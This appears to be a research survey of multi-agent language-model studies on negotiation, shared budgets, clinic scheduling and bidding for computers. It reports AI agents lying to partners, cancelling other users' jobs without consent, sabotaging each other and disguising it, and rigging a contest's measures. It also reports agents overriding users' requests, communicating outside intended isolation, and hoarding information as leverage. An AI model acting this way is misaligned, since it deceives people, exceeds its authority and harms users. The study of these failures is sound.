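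In the second exercise, students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5. The offer covered seven issues, such as salary and location, and both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra code that tracked the other side's aims and planned each message. The students took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 negotiations. This wasn't significantly more than GPT-5's share, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest lead for either side.

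A third exercise, also a negotiation over a job offer, tested how much two negotiators could gain together. Pairs of students reached 0.874 of the maximum, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.960 without the extra code. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students, but Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and GPT-4.1 (0.805) did significantly worse. The paper's headline claim about matching or beating business students therefore applies to GPT-5, not to every strong model.

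These scores also don't measure how an agent gets its share. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% when agents negotiated several issues and 50.4% when they negotiated only a price. Models that lied more than their partners tended to get a somewhat larger share.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) found that open models did much worse against conventional programs. In its simulated freight market, every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then pairs them, giving priority to the prices each side likes best, so an agent can agree on a price and still end up without a partner.

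The main tournament, between nine conventional programs, shows why one-on-one tests aren't enough. One carrier program, trained only in one-on-one negotiations, found a shipper 62% of the time in a balanced market. When shippers were scarce, it found one only 16% of the time, because rival carriers offered lower prices.

The language models played in a smaller market with four agents on each side, where they never faced this scarcity. Nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, and the other four were inconclusive. As carriers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found a shipper every time, but their prices averaged $113 and $136 below the normal rate for the route. This looks like the same readiness to agree that Qian and colleagues saw.

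As a shipper, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any participant, though not by a statistically significant margin. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only 2.5% of the time, but the researchers' computer was too slow to generate most of its answers within the 90-second limit, so that figure doesn't measure how well it bargains. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the tournament doesn't show that today's best models would lose to such programs.

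### One model with three different results

Differences between models explain part of the conflict between these results, but the task, the partner and the measure also matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in the supply-contract study, the business-school exercises and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which includes tests of untrained models haggling over prices:

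| Task | Partner | Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | A copy | Joint surplus after delay | 79.3% | Best of nine models |
| Job offer | A copy | Joint surplus | 75.4% | 87.4% for pairs of students |
| Price | Five opponents | Own share as buyer | 17–30% | 44–50% for o3 |

A habit of settling quickly could explain all three results. In the supply-contract test, where waiting was expensive, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only 2.45 rounds, the fewest of any model. In the job-offer exercise, two agents that settle quickly may miss trades between issues. In the price game, settling quickly gives the surplus to the partner. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but a tester could by limiting the number of rounds.

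A model's results against its own copy can be especially misleading about the share of the surplus it wins. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself in Liang and Xu's study, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, mostly because its copy was a weak seller. Qwen got only 61% when it bought from Gemini 3 Pro, and it kept just 27% when it sold to other companies' top models.

### Do abler models enlarge the total or take more?

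More capable models seem both to increase the joint gain from bargaining and to take more from weaker partners. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, after running over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided on a shared budget. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining.

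A weaker partner can therefore end up with less even when the total surplus grows. Suppose two weak agents create a surplus of 12 and get 6 each. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, raises the surplus to 16 and takes 11, the remaining weak agent gets 5.

Liang and Xu measured this effect within one company's models. When two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus. Replacing the buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share to 52.3%, while replacing the seller instead lowered it to 35.2%. Mixing the two models hardly changed the total surplus, so the stronger model's gain came almost entirely from its partner's share.

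The factors varied in the experiment explain only about 7% of the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in shares. Capability accounts for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency, and the discount factors, which represent patience, account for 90% of the explained variation in shares. The paper's broader conclusion, that capability determines how much value is created and patience determines how it is divided, is therefore too simple. Capability is also a poor guide when comparing models from different companies, as Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller shows.

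The clearest evidence with real goods comes from a market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. As The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports, Claude agents interviewed the employees and then bought and sold their belongings for them. In some runs, each employee's agent was randomly assigned either the large Claude Opus 4.5 or the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

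The employees with Haiku agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. This makes sense, because a buyer who is willing to pay 60 and gets the item for 57 sees only that the price is within budget. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which may have raised the total number of deals or replaced deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

Choosing a better model may help more than writing better instructions. In a follow-up market for books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Aggressive instructions had brought sellers higher prices in the first market, but only because they led to higher opening prices.

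Yale University also compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) doesn't name the models or the winner.

### What agents know about their users and partners

The book market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about which books their users preferred, and negotiating skill can't make up for that. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

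An agent can get a worse deal when it knows more about its partner's priorities. In the car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which of ten terms mattered most to the other side. They scored each agent from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller had this information, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

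The sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but they used this knowledge to please the buyer and asked for little in return. In the coffee and tea example, B would learn that A loves tea and hand over more of it without asking for more coffee. Making agents write down what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer did not bring the deals any closer to the best possible ones.

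Informed sellers also failed to reach a deal more often, in 22% of negotiations compared with 13% when neither side had the information. This difference may be partly due to chance, because two runs of the no-information condition, with 100 negotiations each, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

Some newer models have the opposite problem and use the information too aggressively. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in three kinds of market, with copies of one model on both sides. In the first, two agents traded two goods, much like the coffee and tea. At one level of disclosure, each agent knew only which good its partner preferred. At another, it knew the partner's exact values. The table shows what share of the possible gain they achieved:

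| | Preferred good only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Exact values helped GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 find some good trades they had been missing. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had little to gain because they were already finding nearly the best trades without them. Exact values also let an agent work out how much it can hold back before its partner would refuse, as A did with its two bags of coffee. Erdogan and colleagues found that several models made more counteroffers of this kind when they had the exact values.

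In the second market, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price *p*. With a seller's cost of *c* and a buyer's value of *v*, the score for a deal was

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. In the price game with limits of 40 and 60, a price of 57 scores 0.51. When the agents knew only whether a profitable deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both averaged 0.71. When they knew each other's exact limits, GPT-6 Sol's average rose to 0.83, but Grok 4.7's fell to 0.17. An average of 0.17 could mean that one side took about 96% of the surplus in every game, or that the agents split it evenly in one game out of six and failed to agree in the rest.

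Exact information reduced the gains from trade most in the third market, an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact limits. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay 60 may ask for 58, while the buyer, knowing that the seller's cost is 40, bids 42. In a negotiation they could still compromise, but this auction doesn't allow a second offer, so they lose a surplus of 20.

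## Testing agents at work: shared budgets, calendars and computers

In a game, agents have a few possible moves and usually must each choose one every round. At work, nobody lists their options or assigns points to a user's job. An agent can read a message too late, leave a job half finished or do nothing. Tests with real tools can catch these failures and measure results that matter to users, such as whether a patient got an appointment. Paliskara and colleagues built their test partly because earlier studies of shared resources had measured game payoffs instead.

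Agents have trouble sharing work even when they have the same goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes CooperBench, a Stanford test in which one coding agent did better than two that shared the work.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark, MAMUBench, has 74 scenarios in three settings: the computing cluster that Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The paper also covers a fourth setting, in which software developers compete for testing time before a release.

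In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator serving all users to a team with one agent per user. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. Current models can handle each request in isolation, so differences between the arrangements should mostly come from coordination. Most scenarios ran 20 times per arrangement.

On the cluster, 4 to 16 researchers share one night's token budget. Agents can check a dashboard and pause, resize or cancel any job, including other users' jobs. The score is the total value of the finished jobs divided by the value the best plan would achieve. Agents never see these values and have to infer them from what users say about deadlines and consequences. For example, Viktor's first finished experiment is worth 2.6 points and his tenth is worth 0.15, before weighting for his priority. Finishing five experiments earns 8.15 of his 10 possible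 points.

| | Coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages helped a lot, but the coordinators still scored more than twice as high as the teams. The task is also hard for a single agent. Sonnet 5's teams missed 88% of the possible value and its coordinator still missed 68%, so splitting the work between agents accounts for only 20 of those 88 percentage points.

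Agents have to make room early, because cancelling a job doesn't bring back the tokens it has already used. Omar's and Rosa's jobs together use 180,000 tokens a minute. If their agents cancel them after an hour, the jobs will already have used 10.8 million tokens, enough for two of Viktor's experiments.

### Agents that never act

Jobs on the cluster start automatically, so an agent that does nothing lets its user's jobs take as much as they can, whereas in a fishing game an inactive agent takes nothing. An agent on the cluster has to act in order to yield, and in large teams most agents never did.

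The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a typical team of 16 Sonnet 5 agents, only one or two acted. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent acted during the final third.

The lower scores of larger teams were correlated with low participation, late starts and spending on jobs that never finished. These problems may not have caused the lower scores, and the larger teams also worked on different scenarios.

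GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The cluster's rules allowed any agent to cancel any job, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A tester who looks only at the group's total score would therefore reward agents for cancelling other people's work without asking.

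The comparison between models relies on Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of whether the other agent had consented, which the researchers didn't check against people's judgments.

### Patients, code changes and group orders

In the clinic, urgent patients call when the calendar is already full. An agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient before a deadline and find a new time for the patient who was moved. It succeeds only if both patients end up with appointments. Every caller has their own agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents.

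Many of the failures came from agents yielding too much, leaving routine appointments in place when urgent patients needed the slots. When Opus 5's teams missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient on a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department.

Messaging didn't help most clinic teams, and Opus 5's teams did worse with it. They succeeded with 69.5% of patients when they could message and 81.0% when they couldn't. Agents that couldn't message could still pass on information through shared patient notes, which silent teams on the cluster didn't have.

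In the software setting, four developers each want a fix in the next release. Every fix has to pass automated tests, and the one or two test machines don't have enough time to test them all. In one scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes of testing, but only 105 minutes remain. One fix closes a security hole that the company will announce the next morning. Another adds a formatting option for a tutorial due later that month, and the best plan leaves it out.

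Averaged over three scenarios, Opus 5's teams achieved 81% of the best plan's value, and its coordinators achieved 92%. Sonnet 5's teams achieved 78%, and its coordinators achieved 93%. Every agent had instructions in its notes to help release the most valuable set of fixes. Yet when teams released two fixes, they released the more valuable one first only 19–49% of the time, no better than a random order. Coordinators did so 97–100% of the time.

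Agents can also avoid conflicts over code by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often changed the same files, and most of their changes never made it into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. Testers should therefore measure how much agents work together as well as how often they clash.

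In MAMUBench's group orders, 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together. One person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured this request about twice as often as teams with messages did.

In 94–99% of completed team orders, the ordering agent was working for the person who made the request or had been sent the request in a message. But it had seen the request before ordering in only 47–67% of cases, because agents often paid before new messages reached them. Orders met the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had seen it and 19–36% when it hadn't. Agents also changed orders against the person's wishes at least once in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model.

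### How much of the gap is missing information?

A coordinator starts with every user's request, whereas a team agent starts with only one, so some of the coordinator's lead may come from having more information. The coordinator also serves all the users, while each team agent serves only one.

The clinic offers the best evidence on missing information, because each medical problem came in two versions. In one, the patient gives all the facts about their urgency in a single call. In the other, the facts arrive over two to five calls, and different agents may answer them. The table shows the coordinator's lead over a team with messages, in percentage points:

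| | Facts in one call | Facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Scattered information accounts for nearly the whole lead for the GPT models but makes little difference for Opus 5 and Qwen. When Opus 5's teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent knew everything it needed by the end of the run in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues' statement that missing information is usually not the issue in these scenarios fits Opus 5 much better than the GPT models.

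*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) works out when missing information means an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed. An agent can always choose correctly only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one correct action. If *k* situations look identical and no action is right in more than one of them, the agent can do no better than guess, with a 1/*k* chance of success. Discussion with teammates doesn't help if none of them has the missing fact.

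Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which three different histories looked the same. A model solved all 40 when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved 12 to 17, about as many as it would get by guessing, even when it reasoned longer or took a majority vote.

MAMUBench's teams are in a better position, because their users' requests together contain roughly what the coordinator knows. Agents that can exchange messages could pool this information, but models often do this badly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other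 Claude models did so 17–36% of the time.

On the cluster, a tester could separate the two causes by showing each agent on the team all the users' requests. If the team still did much worse than a coordinator, missing information would not be the main problem.

### Fixes that worked

Paliskara and colleagues needed a different fix for each setting. On the cluster, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the team's size and the lead's instructions. Even leads that could only give advice helped. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

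That last comparison isn't quite fair to the coordinator, because the two agents had different instructions. The lead was told to spend tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have won.

A lead was less useful in the software setting. The table shows the hardest scenario, with one test machine, as a percentage of the best plan's value. Here the "priority order" is a ranking of the four fixes by the release manager:

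| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team with messages | 65% | 55% |
| Team and a lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and must drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Team and a lead that know the order and drop the last fix | 95% | 96% |

Each of the last three rows comes from only four or five runs, so differences such as the gap between Opus 5's 97% and 83% may be due to chance. The priority order also gives agents the answer to the hardest question, what matters most, which the coordinator had to work out for itself.

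In the clinic, adding three instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's. Agents were told to book urgent patients on the same day without passing them on to an alternative, to act on facts they heard from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, both models' teams did better than the coordinators, which didn't have them. For Opus 5, the same-day rule seems to have produced most of the improvement, since every combination of instructions that included it did about equally well.

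For group orders, changing the software worked better than appointing a lead. The researchers reran team orders that had previously failed. With no change, Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 45.5% of the reruns. The rate was 47.4% when only a lead could pay, and 73.1% when the software blocked payment until the paying agent had read all its messages. The same block raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

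Failed cases often succeeded when rerun unchanged, so a tester who adjusts the instructions and reruns a failed case once could easily mistake luck for a fix.

Heng also found that agents reliably kept to a shared limit only when software enforced it. Three agents shared a limit of 20 commands and exceeded it in all five runs, using about three times as many as allowed. When they could see a live count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the software blocked any command after the 20th, they always stayed within the limit, and their average progress on the task didn't fall.

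A hard limit stops agents from exceeding a budget but doesn't determine who should get what. The cluster's budget of 100 million tokens is already a hard limit, and agents that ignore it still finish nothing.

Tests of this kind are expensive. Running every MAMUBench scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents that can exchange messages requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens in total.

### Bidding for one computer

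*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use the chance to negotiate over a shared computer. Five copies of a model each try to rebuild a program from its documentation and a version they can run but whose code they cannot read. They need the computer to run the original, build their own version and test it, but only one agent can use the computer at a time. Each agent has its own deadline, normally 25 minutes per task, and 1,000 credits to bid with.

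Whenever agents want the computer, they go through the same steps:

1. Each states which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how much it bids.
2. Each gives its reasons.
3. Agents can send each other private messages.
4. Each votes on the order, the time for every agent and its own payment, and the software uses the votes to set the schedule.

Time spent waiting in the queue counts against an agent's deadline, but time spent negotiating doesn't. The instructions tell agents to treat bids as the main reason for giving someone a place.

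In one round, three agents running GLM-5.3 each wanted the first turn on the computer, for 120 seconds, and they bid 250, 220 and 150 credits. The lowest bidder wrote to the highest, accepted third place and asked for the favour to count later. The highest bidder agreed.

Nobody had told the agents to make such deals. Kumar and colleagues call lasting rules and promises of this kind "emergent institutions", and had language models label how often they appeared. The table shows the percentage of rounds with each behaviour during the first task:

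| | Trading favours | Forming alliances | Protecting a reputation | Favouring allies over others | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 2 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
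| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Agents running the first four models, which are recent and large, sometimes gave up a better place to keep an earlier promise. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Agents running the other models mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models form more of these agreements. But size may matter as much as age. Luna, which is recent but small, formed no alliances even with more reasoning, and the comparison includes only one older large model, Kimi K2.6.

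Favours, alliances and concern for reputation all fell to zero when GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds. An agent can't keep a promise it has forgotten, but these agents also stopped proposing alliances, which suggests that they made promises only when they expected to benefit later.

Even with memory, many agreements didn't last. Agents increasingly tried to outbid each other. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. The design may have encouraged this, because agents wrote a report after each task on what to do differently, and the tasks were so hard that no model completed one in the first round of tasks. Agents therefore had good reason to abandon whatever they had been doing.

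Some agents eventually bid less when they were short of time. In the first two tasks, GLM-5.3 agents with urgent deadlines bid at least twice as much as those with more time. By the third task, the urgent agents bid an average of 70 credits, compared with 225 for the others. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the urgent agents had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish. When an agent can't finish, leaving the computer to another makes sense for the group, but the agent's user may not want it to give up without asking.

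Alliances can also harm agents outside them. In some rounds, an agent voted for its ally over another agent with a similar request and at least as strong a claim. Two bidders that take turns winning are also acting much like companies that rig auctions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that users with cheaper agents might lose out if stronger agents formed alliances that excluded those agents, but they have not tested this with groups that mix the two.

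The study doesn't establish whether the agreements help or harm the group as a whole. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the agreements with a central scheduler, and the percentages measure how often agents negotiated in a certain way, not how much work they got done.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Sometimes no division of the resource can satisfy everyone. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

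With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one gave up
- truce, where all agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, however, one agent locked out the others before reversing this and making peace. Testers should therefore record what damage agents do before they settle, as well as whether they settle.

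The terms on which agents make peace also matter. Since the three orders were incompatible, the sensible response was to stop and ask a person, and many agents that made peace did so. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest over which language performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up on their users' requests, which was cooperative towards the other agents but not a decision they were entitled to make.

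In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, at times under pressure from other agents.

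## Finding out why an agent fails

Logs record what an agent did but rarely why. An agent that took all the fish from a lake may have miscalculated the effect of its catch, or it may have predicted the effect correctly and taken the fish anyway. These problems need different fixes, and researchers can often tell them apart with a few simple checks that don't require access to the model's internal workings.

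### Four checks

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent about the rules | It gives wrong answers | It doesn't understand the game |
| Replace its partners with a script that plays well | It now succeeds | The partners' play, or clashes between identical copies |
| State the right procedure outright | It now succeeds | It hadn't worked out what to do, or hadn't realised that it should |
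| Pay a small bonus for sharing | It now shares | It could have helped before but didn't |

The tester should make each change separately, starting from the original setup, and run each changed setup several times to rule out luck. An agent that understands the rules but fails under every change may be losing track of the task, for example by overlooking messages.

Piatti and colleagues provide a template for the questions about rules. They wrote four kinds of question about GovSim, their fishing game, and generated 150 problems of each kind by varying the numbers. For a lake with 80 tons of fish, the questions might be:

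- Five agents catch 10 tons each. How much fish is there next month? (60 tons)
- If everyone catches the same amount, how much can each of the five take without shrinking the stock? (8 tons)
- How much can you take without shrinking the stock? (The agent has to form its own view of what the others will do.)
- How much do you take?

An agent that gets the first two right and then takes 20 tons understands the rules well enough, so the cause lies elsewhere.

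The scripted partner should do everything a good partner would, such as answering each request at once. If the agent still fails, its own play is at fault. Letting scripts play every role also helps, because a task that even they can't complete may be impossible.

The bonus is most informative when helping doesn't lower an agent's own payoff, because then even a tiny reward gives a selfish agent a reason to help. It has to be larger in a social dilemma, where helping means giving up points. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. A bonus of more than 2 points for cooperating would make cooperation the selfish choice, so an agent that cooperated would show only that it follows its payoffs.

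### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applied most of these checks to eight models from 2025. Ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds, each starting with a different subset of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks that each need four pieces, and a public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and hand in finished tasks as often as they like, and they lose nothing by doing so. A sender keeps its own copy.

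The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate. An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it hands in, so it neither gains nor loses by helping. The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send everything others ask for, and hand in tasks as soon as they are complete. A script that follows this policy completes 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange. In one version, software made the requests and the agents had to answer them. In another, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and hand in the tasks. The researchers also tried a protocol that spelled out the best policy, and a bonus of $1,000 per piece sent, a tenth of what a task pays. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total. The last two columns combine the original scores with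 the reported gains.

| | Original | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
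| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

o3 is the clearest case of a model that could help but didn't. Its agents completed 95% of the maximum when software answered their requests, so they knew how to ask for pieces and hand in tasks. When they only had to answer requests, they reached 15%. The bonus nearly tripled their original score.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Its agents usually sent what others needed, but they did poorly even when every request got an answer, so they must have asked for too little or failed to hand in their tasks.

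Someone reading only the logs would have misjudged why o3 failed. In the original version, its agents handed in only 45% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, which looks like incompetence.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack skill, while bonuses help models that withhold information. Their results only loosely support this. GPT-5-mini withheld information but gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, and the protocol barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reason may be that the protocol both explains an efficient procedure and orders agents to send what others ask for. A tester could separate these effects by giving agents only the steps for asking and handing in, and then only the step for sending.

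o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests in the original version, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Unwillingness to help can't be the whole story. The agents may have had trouble with the number of automated requests, or they may share more readily when they are asking for something themselves.

The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game called for trading. Such notes may only justify a choice the agent had already made. But if they are accurate, o3 seems to have mistaken a team task for a negotiation rather than acted selfishly, since withholding information earned it nothing.

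### Do agents fail to look ahead?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses in GovSim to the models' inability to work out how greedy catches will affect the group over time. Models that scored better on the four kinds of question also made their resources last longer. Scores on basic questions about the rules accounted for 69% of the variation in survival time, and scores on choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92%.

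The second figure is less impressive because choosing a sustainable catch is a small version of the game. More capable models also tend to do better on most tests, which would produce correlations like these even if foresight played no part.

An experiment provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons. But the sentence included the exact sustainable amount, so the agents didn't have to calculate it and all had the same number to agree on. The added sentence may therefore have helped without improving their foresight.

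*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested foresight more directly. Copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They were told that another round was 99% likely each time, and were shown between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation fell as this record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern the researchers call the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it was shown two past rounds and in 21% when it was shown 80. Some declines were small, such as Mistral 7B's drop from 38% to 35% in a trust game, where one player invests and another decides whether to return some of the proceeds.

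In the other ten combinations, cooperation never fell below 95%, and the agents wrote more about the long term in their reasoning. The researchers therefore trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning about a public goods game, selected without regard to the final choice. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. In the trust game, which wasn't part of the training, it rose from 35% to 100%.

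This does not strongly support the foresight explanation, because 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation and Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Testing it with a partner that always defects would help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that looks ahead should soon stop cooperating.

In another experiment with the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, and the models cooperated much more. The number of visible rounds was the same, so the models must have been reacting to what the record contained. If an agent starts well and later turns hostile, a tester can also show it an edited history and ask for the same decision again.

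But poor foresight doesn't explain a failure like o3's, because an agent doesn't need to reason about the future when it has been told to help and loses nothing by helping.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

People sometimes give on impulse and keep their money when they have time to think. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, argue that language models behave similarly. They compared models with and without extended reasoning in single-round games, running each game 100 times. Their public goods game had four players and doubled every contribution. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

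| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with thinking turned off or on. It also shows a much smaller drop in cooperation than the OpenAI and Gemini pairs, where the two models may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with.

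Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. This too compares one model with itself, but GPT-4o wrote the steps, and one of its plans ended with a step to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning through such a step is likely to favour keeping the money.

A low rate may not be a mistake in a single round, but its harm is clearer when the game repeats. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but the group earned less with each additional o1 agent.

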